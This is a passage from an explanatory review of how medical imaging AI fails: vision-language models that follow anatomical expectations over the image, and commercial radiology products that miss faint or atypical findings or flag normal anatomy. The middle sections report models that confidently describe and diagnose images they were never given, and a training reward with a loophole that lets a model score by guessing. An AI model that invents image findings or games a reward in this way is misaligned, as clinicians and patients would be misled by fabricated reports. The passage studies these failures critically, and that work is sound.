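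The four models were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Pixtral and Llama 3.2, and Janus Pro from early 2025. All scored around 50%. Wolf and colleagues then scored the left-right answers against standard anatomy instead of the image. GPT-4o's score rose from 51% to 76% and Pixtral's from 51% to 57%. About three quarters of GPT-4o's left-right answers therefore matched the usual arrangement of the organs, although the image often showed something else.

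Confusion between the patient's left and the picture's left cannot fully explain the models' errors. Scans conventionally show the patient's right side on the left of the picture, so a model might have answered according to the patient's left despite the instructions. But "above" and "below" referred only to the picture, and the models did no better on those questions.

Wolf and colleagues placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the organs in CT slices and asked models about the organs' relative positions. When the question included both the organ names and the markers, GPT-4o's best score was 60% and Pixtral's 55%. When it mentioned only the markers, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85% and Pixtral 76%. Both models could judge positions reasonably well, but were much less accurate when the question named the organs.

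That is evidence that the learned prior plays a role, but the marker question is also easier because a model can answer it without recognising any organ. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 had trouble even with markers on a plain white background, so little can be inferred about anatomical expectations from their errors on the scans.

Bravo, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See*, found a similar pattern in endoscopy, where a camera films the inside of the body. When given anatomical names, GPT-4o scored 68% on the original images, 61% on flipped ones and 46% on rotated ones. It scored 87% when given only markers.

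### Taking the image away

Removing the image shows how well a model can answer from the question alone. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) selected 60 Italian medical exam questions that seemed to require their images, then replaced each image with a blank.

| | With the real image | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 88% | 80% |
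| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental version) | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 83% | 77% |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's larger drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, but much of it came from refusals to answer without a picture. Those refusals are good behaviour but do not show how the model uses a picture when it has one. The other three models often described details of images they had not been given. GPT-5-mini, for instance, correctly identified heart-monitor electrodes on a chest X-ray it had not received and described their regular spacing.

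In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about images, with no image attached, to several models from late 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models did this less often in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use.

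With no image provided, GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke on a brain MRI. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans, skin photographs and slides, most of its answers named a disease, often an urgent one such as a heart attack or melanoma. A model's default answer is therefore not always a normal finding. It tends to give the textbook number when asked how many kidneys there are, but a request for a diagnosis suggests that something is wrong. If an upload fails without warning, report-drafting software could produce a plausible report without an image.

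Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and more on the medical benchmarks. Part of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scores 80% with images could score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 63% of its usual accuracy.

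Researchers trained a 2024 language model with 3 billion parameters, which could not process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Luck cannot explain this result. The questions and answer options evidently contained patterns that revealed many of the answers. This is mainly a finding about the benchmark, but it undermines any claim based on such a test that a model reads chest X-rays better than radiologists.

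As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models could answer without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored 15% on the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, compared with 62% on the full set. Random guessing would score 20%, since each question has five options. Because the filter discards questions whose wording suggests the right answer, it keeps those with misleading wording, which resemble atypical cases. This selection partly explains the low scores, and Asadi and colleagues caution against treating them as absolute measures.

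### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image creates an artificial situation, and some models respond by refusing to answer. Replacing it with a different image is closer to normal use. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they then replaced the X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. In one version, the finding was present in both X-rays or absent from both. In the other, it was present in only one, so the correct answer changed.

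| | Correct answers that changed, same status | Correct answers that changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (2026) | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (first version 2023) | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% |

An ideal system would change none of its answers in the first column and all of them in the second. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the status had changed. The first three models clearly responded to the images, but when a change in status made their correct answers wrong, they kept about half of those answers.

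Gemma 4 answered correctly for 78% of the new X-rays with the same status and 54% of those with the opposite status. An inaccurate system that did not favour either answer would be right about equally often on both. The difference suggests that certain questions make the model favour a certain answer, whichever X-ray comes with them. The classifier shows a similar gap although it receives no written question, so this kind of bias does not require language.

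The effect varied widely between findings, which a single figure for how much a model relies on images would not show. The systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

The study also tested a text-only version of MedGemma 27B. It answered 55% of all the questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral Small 4 did with the images. It scored 92% on a block of questions in which the finding was always present, because it usually answered yes. On questions that depended on the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues compared balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any system that always gives the same answer. Gemma 4 reached 63% and the text-only MedGemma 53%.

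Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers, compared with 10% to 15% when a box of the same size covered a similar region elsewhere. Two radiologists who took a version of the same test changed 38% and 13% of theirs. Disease often leaves signs outside the marked area, so an unchanged answer may have a good basis and doesn't by itself show that a model neglected the image. The same caution applies to *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026).

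The radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the evidence. On average, it was slightly lower for correct answers that changed when the marked region was removed than for correct answers that stayed the same. Average confidence in wrong answers was 81% to 98%.

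When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, Gemma 4 declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings, usually because the picture showed no chest. It declined all of them when given no image. At least one model from 2026 therefore avoids the invented descriptions that Asadi and colleagues found, although it still kept many outdated answers when the replacement was a different chest X-ray.

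Vision-language models may be especially prone to ignoring the image when it is a medical one. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models were all from the 2025 Qwen2.5-VL family or medical versions of it. They answered fewer of the medical questions correctly to begin with, which probably left less room for accuracy to fall.

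### Where the error arises

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to convert the image into numbers. A language model then combines those numbers with the question and generates an answer. The encoder could fail to capture the sixth finger, or the language model could receive that information and still answer "five" because hands usually have five fingers. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

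Mayer and colleagues examined two open models, Qwen3-VL 8B and MedMO-8B-Next. They averaged the encoder's output over each image and measured the distances between these averages. For nine of the ten most frequent questions, the closest pair of one typical and one atypical image was closer together than two typical images usually were. The encoder may hardly register the variants, but this result is weak evidence of that, because the closest of many pairs will almost always be closer than an average pair, and averaging over a whole image can hide a detail as small as an extra finger.

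Mayer and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B to draw a box around each kidney, finger or other structure instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on 84% of typical images and 10% of atypical ones. They take this as a sign that the failure occurs before the model puts its answer into words. But the language model also generates the boxes, so its learned bias toward typical anatomy could affect them as well. The result is also not evidence about task-specific detectors, which work differently.

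The success of the reversed prompt, however, suggests that text has an influence, so Mayer and colleagues think both stages probably contribute.

Research on everyday pictures gives more reason to suspect the later stage. According to *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), earlier studies could still detect the visual evidence in a model's internal activity when the prior had determined the answer. In the paper's own experiments, the influences that decided between prior and image added up in log-odds in ten of eleven open models. Bayes' rule combines evidence in the same way, but this result does not show that the models give each influence the right weight.

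Blurring the object that contradicted the prior made most models less likely to follow the image, but sharpening it or cropping the picture around it did not make them follow the image more often. Intervening directly on a model's internal processing also failed to correct the error on natural photographs. Nobody has shown that these results hold for anatomical variants, which are often subtler than an oddly coloured fruit.

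The nearest medical evidence comes from *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026). The researchers gave a model an image and a multiple-choice question, and recorded its internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, just before it began its answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct option from those numbers. They left the model unchanged and trained the probe on at most 1,000 questions with known answers.

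The probe was usually much more accurate than the model's reply. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, Gemma 3 4B answered 57% correctly, while a probe of its activations reached 86%. In one example, the model accurately described a lumpy, bluish mass but concluded that it was a cartilage tumour and answered "yes". The probe correctly predicted "no". Nourbakhsh and colleagues infer that models often contain the information they need but fail to express it.

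That inference needs some qualification, because a probe trained on 1,000 answers can also learn which answers tend to follow which questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested for this by training new probes on blank images. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the probe's accuracy fell by 16 points on SLAKE, a general medical benchmark, from 84% to 68%, and by 7 points on VQA-RAD, from 75% to 68%. On VQA-RAD, the probe with blank images did about as well as the prompted model did with real ones (70%).

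The comparison is fairer when the model also gets some training on the benchmark. With that training, the probe still led by 5 points on SLAKE and 11 on VQA-RAD, but its advantage disappeared on PathVQA, where it had been largest. Some usable visual information seems to go unused, though less than the headline figures suggest. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Their questions came from standard benchmarks, so it remains unknown whether a probe could detect a horseshoe kidney from a model's activations when the model's answer describes two separate kidneys.

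### Training a model to depend on the image

If the information is there, training might teach a model to use it. Training usually rewards correct answers, but a model can earn that reward by getting better at guessing from the question. The model that Zafar and colleagues found to be almost as accurate without images as with them was a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that other researchers had trained this way on medical images. It scored only 2 points higher than the original model when both had images, but 20 points higher when neither did.

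The researchers' own method, CORAL, adds a second reward. For each training image, they found a very similar one with a different correct answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly on the original and another half point if its answer changed when they swapped in the similar image. A model that answered from the question alone would never earn the half point.

CORAL raised accuracy on 400 medical questions from 57% to 63%. It also reduced the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right when the image was cut into pieces and shuffled, from 14% to 6%. Other measures moved in the wrong direction. CORAL gave the same answer to the real and the shuffled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model, and its accuracy without any image rose from 35% to 51%.

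Much of the improvement in score may therefore come from better guessing. Zafar and colleagues trained and tested CORAL partly on questions from the same benchmarks, so it could have learned patterns specific to those benchmarks. The reward also has a loophole, since a model earns the half point for any change of answer, even from one wrong option to another. Zafar and colleagues report the unfavourable result and suggest giving the second reward more weight.

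Another approach is to improve the training questions. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, built a collection of about 450,000 examples. For its core, they generated questions from figures in biomedical papers, rejected those that could be answered without the figure, and added explanations drawn from the papers' text. Training on the collection raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B by 21.2%, and the model's explanations also scored better for describing what the images showed. These results are promising, but a text-only model beat radiologists on ReXVQA, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model is relying more on the image. Testing with swapped images would give stronger evidence.

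Mayer and colleagues propose adding rare variants to the training data. Few such images exist, so an image generator trained on them might not produce realistic ones. Hospitals and medical societies would have to collect real images deliberately.

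## What commercial radiology products miss and overcall

Most imaging AI in hospitals is task-specific products, not vision-language models. Researchers usually study these products' errors by running them on scans from past patients whose outcomes are known, then comparing the products' marks with those outcomes. Radiologists then examine each error and assign a cause.

A review of this kind can show which findings a product tends to miss and which harmless features it marks as disease, but not how many patients would have been harmed, since in practice a radiologist also reads the scan. Its explanations for the errors are informed guesses. A radiologist can see that dense tissue covers a missed tumour, but not whether that is why the software gave it a low score.

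### Invasive breast cancers

Ok Hee Woo of Korea University Guro Hospital and colleagues ran a commercial mammography product, Lunit Insight MMG, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with a total of 1,097 invasive breast cancers. According to Yee, in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*, the software failed to mark the correct location of 154 cancers (14%). Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the software had missed, judged whether each one looked suspicious enough to act on. They considered 95 of the 154 actionable. A further review assigned these causes:

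| Reason for the miss | Actionable cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense breast tissue hid the tumour | 56 |
| The tumour lay outside the usual glandular area | 22 |
| Architectural distortion: tissue pulled out of shape, often with no distinct mass | 12 |
| Amorphous calcifications: specks of calcium with no clear shape | 5 |

Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that the tumours the software missed were often in the layer of fat behind the gland or beneath the nipple. They also tended to be at an earlier stage. *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025) reports that 18% of the women with missed cancers had cancer in the armpit lymph nodes, compared with 31% of those whose cancers the software found. Women with missed cancers were also about five years younger on average, and a larger share of their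 tumours measured 2 cm or less.

The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors; 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack both these receptors and high levels of the protein HER2; and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. Rarity does not explain these differences, since hormone-receptor-positive tumours, which the software missed most often, make up about 70% of all breast cancers. In *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, says the other two types are easier to see because HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications and triple-negative ones tend to be bulkier.

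Only 34 of the 95 actionable misses were atypical, meaning that the tumour had an unusual location or form. The other 61 were indistinct calcifications or tumours behind dense tissue. One was a 1.1 cm mass in a 42-year-old woman, partly covered by dense tissue. It had spiky edges, a textbook sign of breast cancer, and all three radiologists found it suspicious, but the software did not mark it. The division is rough, since a tumour in an unusual place can also be faint.

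### How the choice of cases changes the result

Every woman in Woo's study had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. The 14% miss rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary screening either. Hall notes that over 70% of the women had dense breasts, which probably raised the rate, and that over 40% of the mammograms were in the most suspicious category, which probably lowered it. The radiologists who judged the cancers actionable may also have been more likely to suspect cancer than they would be in a screening clinic. Even so, Song notes that radiologists also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed.

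Other studies leave out difficult cases. *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software* tested a fracture detector, BoneView, on children's X-rays, and accepted only diagnoses on which the original report and a second radiologist agreed. This makes the reference diagnoses more reliable, but it excludes images ambiguous enough for two specialists to disagree, which probably include a disproportionate share of atypical cases.

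The reference standard, meaning what researchers count as the correct answer, can matter even more. Wiklund and Medson (2024), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, studied an Aidoc product that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Abdominal scans include the lowest part of the lungs, where a radiologist concentrating on the abdomen can easily overlook a clot. Judged against the radiologists' reports, the software found 46 of 50 clots (92%). A radiologist then reread 874 randomly chosen scans without seeing the software's results and found 15 clots, of which the software had flagged 6 (40%).

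The original reports mentioned none of the nine clots that the software missed in that sample. A study that relies on reports cannot count a finding that both the radiologist and the software overlooked, so it overestimates sensitivity. The 40% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 15 clots (95% confidence interval 16% to 68%), but even the upper end is well below 92%.

### Normal anatomy marked as disease

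Children's bones lengthen at growth plates, bands of cartilage that appear on an X-ray as dark lines and can resemble fractures. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model trained to find fractures near the top of the thigh bone in children under eight. On 82 X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the model missed 5 of 26 fractures and raised false alarms on 5 of the 56 X-rays without one. Some of the false alarms were normal growth plates, which it marked as fractures with confidence scores above 0.73, when a score of 0.25 was enough to produce a mark.

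Every training image came from a young child, so these growth plates were not rare in the data. But 77% of the children in the training set had a fracture, and the relative shortage of normal hips may have led the model to overcall fractures. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician who read the same X-rays also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures.

Commercial products can mistake children's growth plates for fractures. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, a fracture detector had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%, and growth plates accounted for more than half of its false positives. It also often marked children's irregularly shaped toes as fractured.

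Commercial products also miss some unusual injuries in children. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested three products on X-rays from 3,013 children. Sensitivity was 88% to 95% for the lower leg and forearm, but 73% to 92% for the elbow, and it was notably lower for some fracture types specific to children. *Small lesion–high risk* found one product good at detecting most of the fractures that often lead to legal claims, but inadequate for Monteggia fractures, in which the ulna breaks and the other forearm bone dislocates at the elbow. The paper advises doctors to check the elbow joint whenever only the ulna seems broken.

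Adult spines also contain many harmless shapes that resemble injuries. *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* examined a product for detecting collapsed vertebrae on CT scans. At a threshold of 20%, its false alarms included 146 patients with vertebrae slightly wedged by natural curvature or wear, 43 with irregular surfaces where the vertebra meets the disc, and 7 with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine.

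### Scars, clips and calcifications

Mammograms look different after breast surgery or a biopsy, which many women have had. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24,427 screening mammograms that radiologists had read with the help of Transpara, which rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. About one woman in five had a history of breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast to show where they took tissue.

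| | Neither | Previous surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Cancers in examinations rated intermediate or elevated | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Cancers that the software marked | 86.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Women without cancer rated elevated | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| PPV of an elevated rating | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

False alarms at the elevated level roughly doubled, and the marks sometimes fell on a clip or an old scar. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so lower prevalence does not explain the lower positive predictive value (PPV).

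It is less clear whether the software also missed more cancers. In the second row of figures, a cancer counts as found if the whole examination was rated high enough, even if the software marked a harmless scar instead of the tumour. In the third row, a cancer counts only if the software marked the right place, which Ambinder and colleagues consider more clinically meaningful. The difference between the groups is larger in the third row, but it could easily be due to chance because the smaller groups had only about 20 cancers each. Transpara marks at most two findings per view, so scars and clips might take both marks and leave a tumour unmarked. Ambinder and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

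Ordinary calcifications cause many false alarms even without surgery. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms from women who had no cancer diagnosis over the next six years. Both Lunit's product and a research model had placed these mammograms in their top 5% for risk. In 72% of the mammograms, Lunit's product had marked calcifications alone. Most of these were amorphous, the type involved in five of the actionable misses in Woo's study. Making the software more sensitive to amorphous calcifications might catch a few more cancers, but would also produce more false alarms.

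Earlier mammograms help radiologists assess calcifications, because those that have not changed for years are less worrying. Norwegian radiologists judged 93% of marked mammograms normal when they had earlier images for comparison, and 58% of a separate set when they did not.

### Diseases the developers left out

Two older studies show how products perform on diseases outside their training. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave Smarturgences, a French product, ten mock versions of a test that British radiologists must pass to qualify. Each contained 30 X-rays, and a pass required 27 correct answers. The software passed two of the ten when the researchers excluded images of body parts it could not interpret, and none when they counted those images as errors. The 26 newly qualified radiologists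 passed four on average.

One X-ray showed Paget's disease, which had thickened and enlarged part of the pelvis. Twenty-five of the 26 radiologists recognised it. The software labelled the image normal because its developers had trained it to detect seven findings, such as fractures and dislocations, and Paget's disease was not among them.

In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran a Samsung product on 5,722 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in Sheffield. Its developers had trained it on nodules, which measure less than 3 cm, but not on larger masses. Of the cancers it missed, 22 were visible on the X-ray, and about 14 of these were masses larger than 3 cm. The software had learned to detect a particular appearance, so it could miss a large tumour that a person who can recognise small ones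 would hardly overlook.

The researchers used two reference standards. Sensitivity was 54.5% for nodules in the radiologists' reports and 60.9% for cancers that a team of specialists later diagnosed. The radiologists' own reports had identified 66.3% of those cancers. The larger difference was in false alarms:

| | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 943 | 110 |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 98.0% |
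| PPV | 5.6% | 35.7% |

Normal or variant anatomy contributed to 69.9% of the software's false alarms. The software marked the ends of the first ribs and a nipple shadow, as well as a pacemaker and a breast implant. The paper combines normal and variant anatomy in one percentage, so the share due to true variants is unknown.

Each study tested one early version of a product (Smarturgences 1.17.0 and version 1.0 of the Samsung software), so their figures should not be applied to current releases. Results for other products suggest that detection of lung cancer has improved more than specificity. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three products each detected more suspected lung cancers than the first radiologist to read the X-ray, including when the researchers counted only nodules and masses. But the products made 0.065 to 0.147 false marks per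 examination, compared with 0.002 for the radiologists. The Samsung product made 0.18, though in a different population.

The datasets used to develop fracture detectors have also grown. BoneView's developers originally used 60,170 X-rays and now use more than 300,000, 30% of them from children. More images of fractures may help with growth plates, but not with Paget's disease.

### Faint findings and disputed scans

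Many of the remaining misses have little to do with unusual anatomy or disease. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested CINA-CSpine, which detects neck fractures, on 328 CT scans. Some of the researchers work for its maker, Avicenna.AI. The software found 140 of 155 fractured necks. In the 15 it missed, the broken pieces had moved no more than about 3 mm, and no fracture was longer than 10 mm. Its 14 false alarms were more often due to atypical features, including six cases of age-related wear and three old fractures.

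Two radiologists disagreed about 25 of the scans, and a third decided the answer. On those scans the software was right 15 times and the two radiologists 12 and 13 times. Sung and colleagues suggest that the software could therefore help as a second reader. But the comparison is unfair to the radiologists. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so choosing scans on which the radiologists disagreed limits their average score to about half, but doesn't limit the software's score.

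The product was less reliable on the scans that had divided the radiologists, with errors on 10 of the 25 disputed scans (40%) and 19 of the other 303 (6%). Sung and colleagues had excluded eight scans that the radiologists could not settle. They had also excluded patients with metal implants in the neck, so the results don't show how the product performs on surgically repaired necks.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, compared breast cancers that Lunit's product had missed with cancers that human readers had missed. The 15 missed by the software had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 missed by people had a median size of 21 mm. Fourteen radiologists who later examined the images also tended to rate the cancers missed by people as more visible and more suspicious, although they often disagreed with one another.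 The sample is small, and the study selected only cancers on which the software and at least one reader had differed, so it leaves out those that everyone missed.

Faint findings and atypical findings need different remedies. Better image quality or a lower detection threshold may reveal a faint fracture, but neither will help a nodule detector recognise a mass it was never trained to find. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) lists anatomical variation, rare diseases, complicated changes after surgery and foreign objects among the causes of failure in practice. Error reviews confirm most of that list, but they include too few rare diseases to estimate how often each one causes a miss.

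### Findings that radiologists miss

Software can also detect things that people overlook. After the Swedish hospitals introduced the Aidoc product, radiologists reported 50 clots in 8,765 abdominal scans, up from 10 in 8,026 before. Most of these patients had come for other reasons, such as abdominal pain or an infection. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the increase, but the software had flagged 46 of the 50 clots.

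In the mock examinations, most radiologists gave the wrong answer for 20 of the 300 X-rays, and the software was right on 10 of those. It found a wrist fracture that all 26 radiologists had missed. It also flagged as uncertain a fracture of the hamate, a small wrist bone that rarely breaks. Only 7 radiologists had identified that fracture. The software had learned to detect fractures in general, so it could find one in an unusual place. None of the 10 X-rays showed a disease outside the software's list.

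Evidence from breast screening is mixed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes an algorithm that correctly located about a third of them on the earlier mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*, the cancers it found tended to be larger and had more often spread to the lymph nodes. But some marks may fall on areas where a radiologist would see nothing to act on. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, of which 11% were clear misses that software had correctly marked, or 22% if cancers with minimal but significant signs are included.

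Radiologists do not always act on a correct mark. Ambinder and colleagues found 18 interval cancers among women whose radiologists had Transpara's marks available when reading their mammograms. In three of these cases, the software had marked the right place, but the radiologists had not called the women back. Transpara had rated all three as intermediate, the same rating it gave about 35% of women without cancer.

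## Performance when hospitals, scanners and patients change

Most of the error reviews above tested a product on one collection of scans. Shift studies measure how much a model's performance changes when the scans come from elsewhere. Researchers train a model on some of the scans from a group of hospitals, then test it on the rest (internal testing) and on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data (external testing). The training data for commercial products are often secret, so researchers can usually only compare a product's performance between hospitals or scanners.

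Studies compare sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, and often the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the scans. Some also check calibration by plotting how often the disease occurred against the probability the model gave. For a calibrated model, the plot has a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high probabilities tend to be too high and low ones too low.

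### A model that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained models on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external testing.

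| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined model's AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set is misleading. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the models trained on a single source. Its advantage on the mixed set came from distinguishing between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

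Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own. Training at a single hospital would not remove such cues. Another network perfectly separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

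Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models exploited this clue by building training sets with the same overall prevalence, 5%, but different splits between the hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at each hospital, AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. Part of the original difference in prevalence came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

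### External tests from 2025 and 2026

Imaging AI often scores lower at new hospitals. Stogiannos and colleagues cite research that found drops of up to 24%. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of algorithms performed worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

Hahlbohm and colleagues tested a model that had come second in a 2020 competition to detect blood clots in the lungs. It did well on CT scans from 1,038 patients in Dresden, with an AUC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, but its sensitivity depended heavily on where the clots were.

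| Clot nearest the heart | Patients | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arteries of the lungs | 136 | 0 | 100% |
| Lobar or segmental branches | 303 | 55 | 82% |
| Subsegmental branches only | 72 | 45 | 38% |

The move to Dresden probably does not explain the result in the last row. The competition had concentrated on clots down to the segmental branches, so the model might have missed smaller ones anywhere. Five of its 17 apparent false alarms were real clots that the hospital's initial labels had missed. In another, it mistook a chest drain for a clot.

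Some products perform well across different hospitals and scanners. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* reports that one prostate MRI product reached an AUC of at least 0.83 at every site, regardless of the scanner's age or field strength. Its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 67% at a threshold fixed beforehand.

A good AUC does not determine how many patients a given threshold will affect. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with AUCs of 84% to 89% in three external groups. Compared with the radiologists who read the scans, the model at one threshold more than doubled unnecessary biopsies in a screening group where its AUC was 89%, but reduced them by over 19% in another group where its AUC was 84%. Differences between the radiologists may account for part of this contrast.

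Calibration can also worsen. *Differentiating Fat-Poor Angiomyolipoma from Renal Cell Carcinoma Using Contrast-Enhanced CT* describes a model that distinguishes cancer from an atypical form of a benign kidney tumour. This form resembles cancer because it lacks the visible fat by which doctors usually recognise the tumour. At an outside hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.803, but its calibration slope was below 1, so a doctor who took its probabilities literally would be overconfident.

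### The same threshold on two machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. A threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity overall. At that threshold, sensitivity was 90.5% and specificity 76.9% on Siemens machines, but 65.7% and 95.4% on Philips machines.

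Suppose that each type of machine examines 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, which is close to the rate in the study.

| Machine and threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 23 | 54 | 6 | 2,296 |
| Philips, 23 | 39 | 21 | 457 |
| Siemens, 37 | 53 | 7 | 1,233 |
| Philips, 16 | 46 | 14 | 795 |

The software generally gave Philips images lower scores. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 28 on Philips machines and 75 on Siemens machines. The last two rows use the thresholds that Blum and colleagues calculated for each machine. Separate thresholds help, but a score of 20 is then suspicious on one machine and unremarkable on the other, which could confuse a radiologist who reads images from both.

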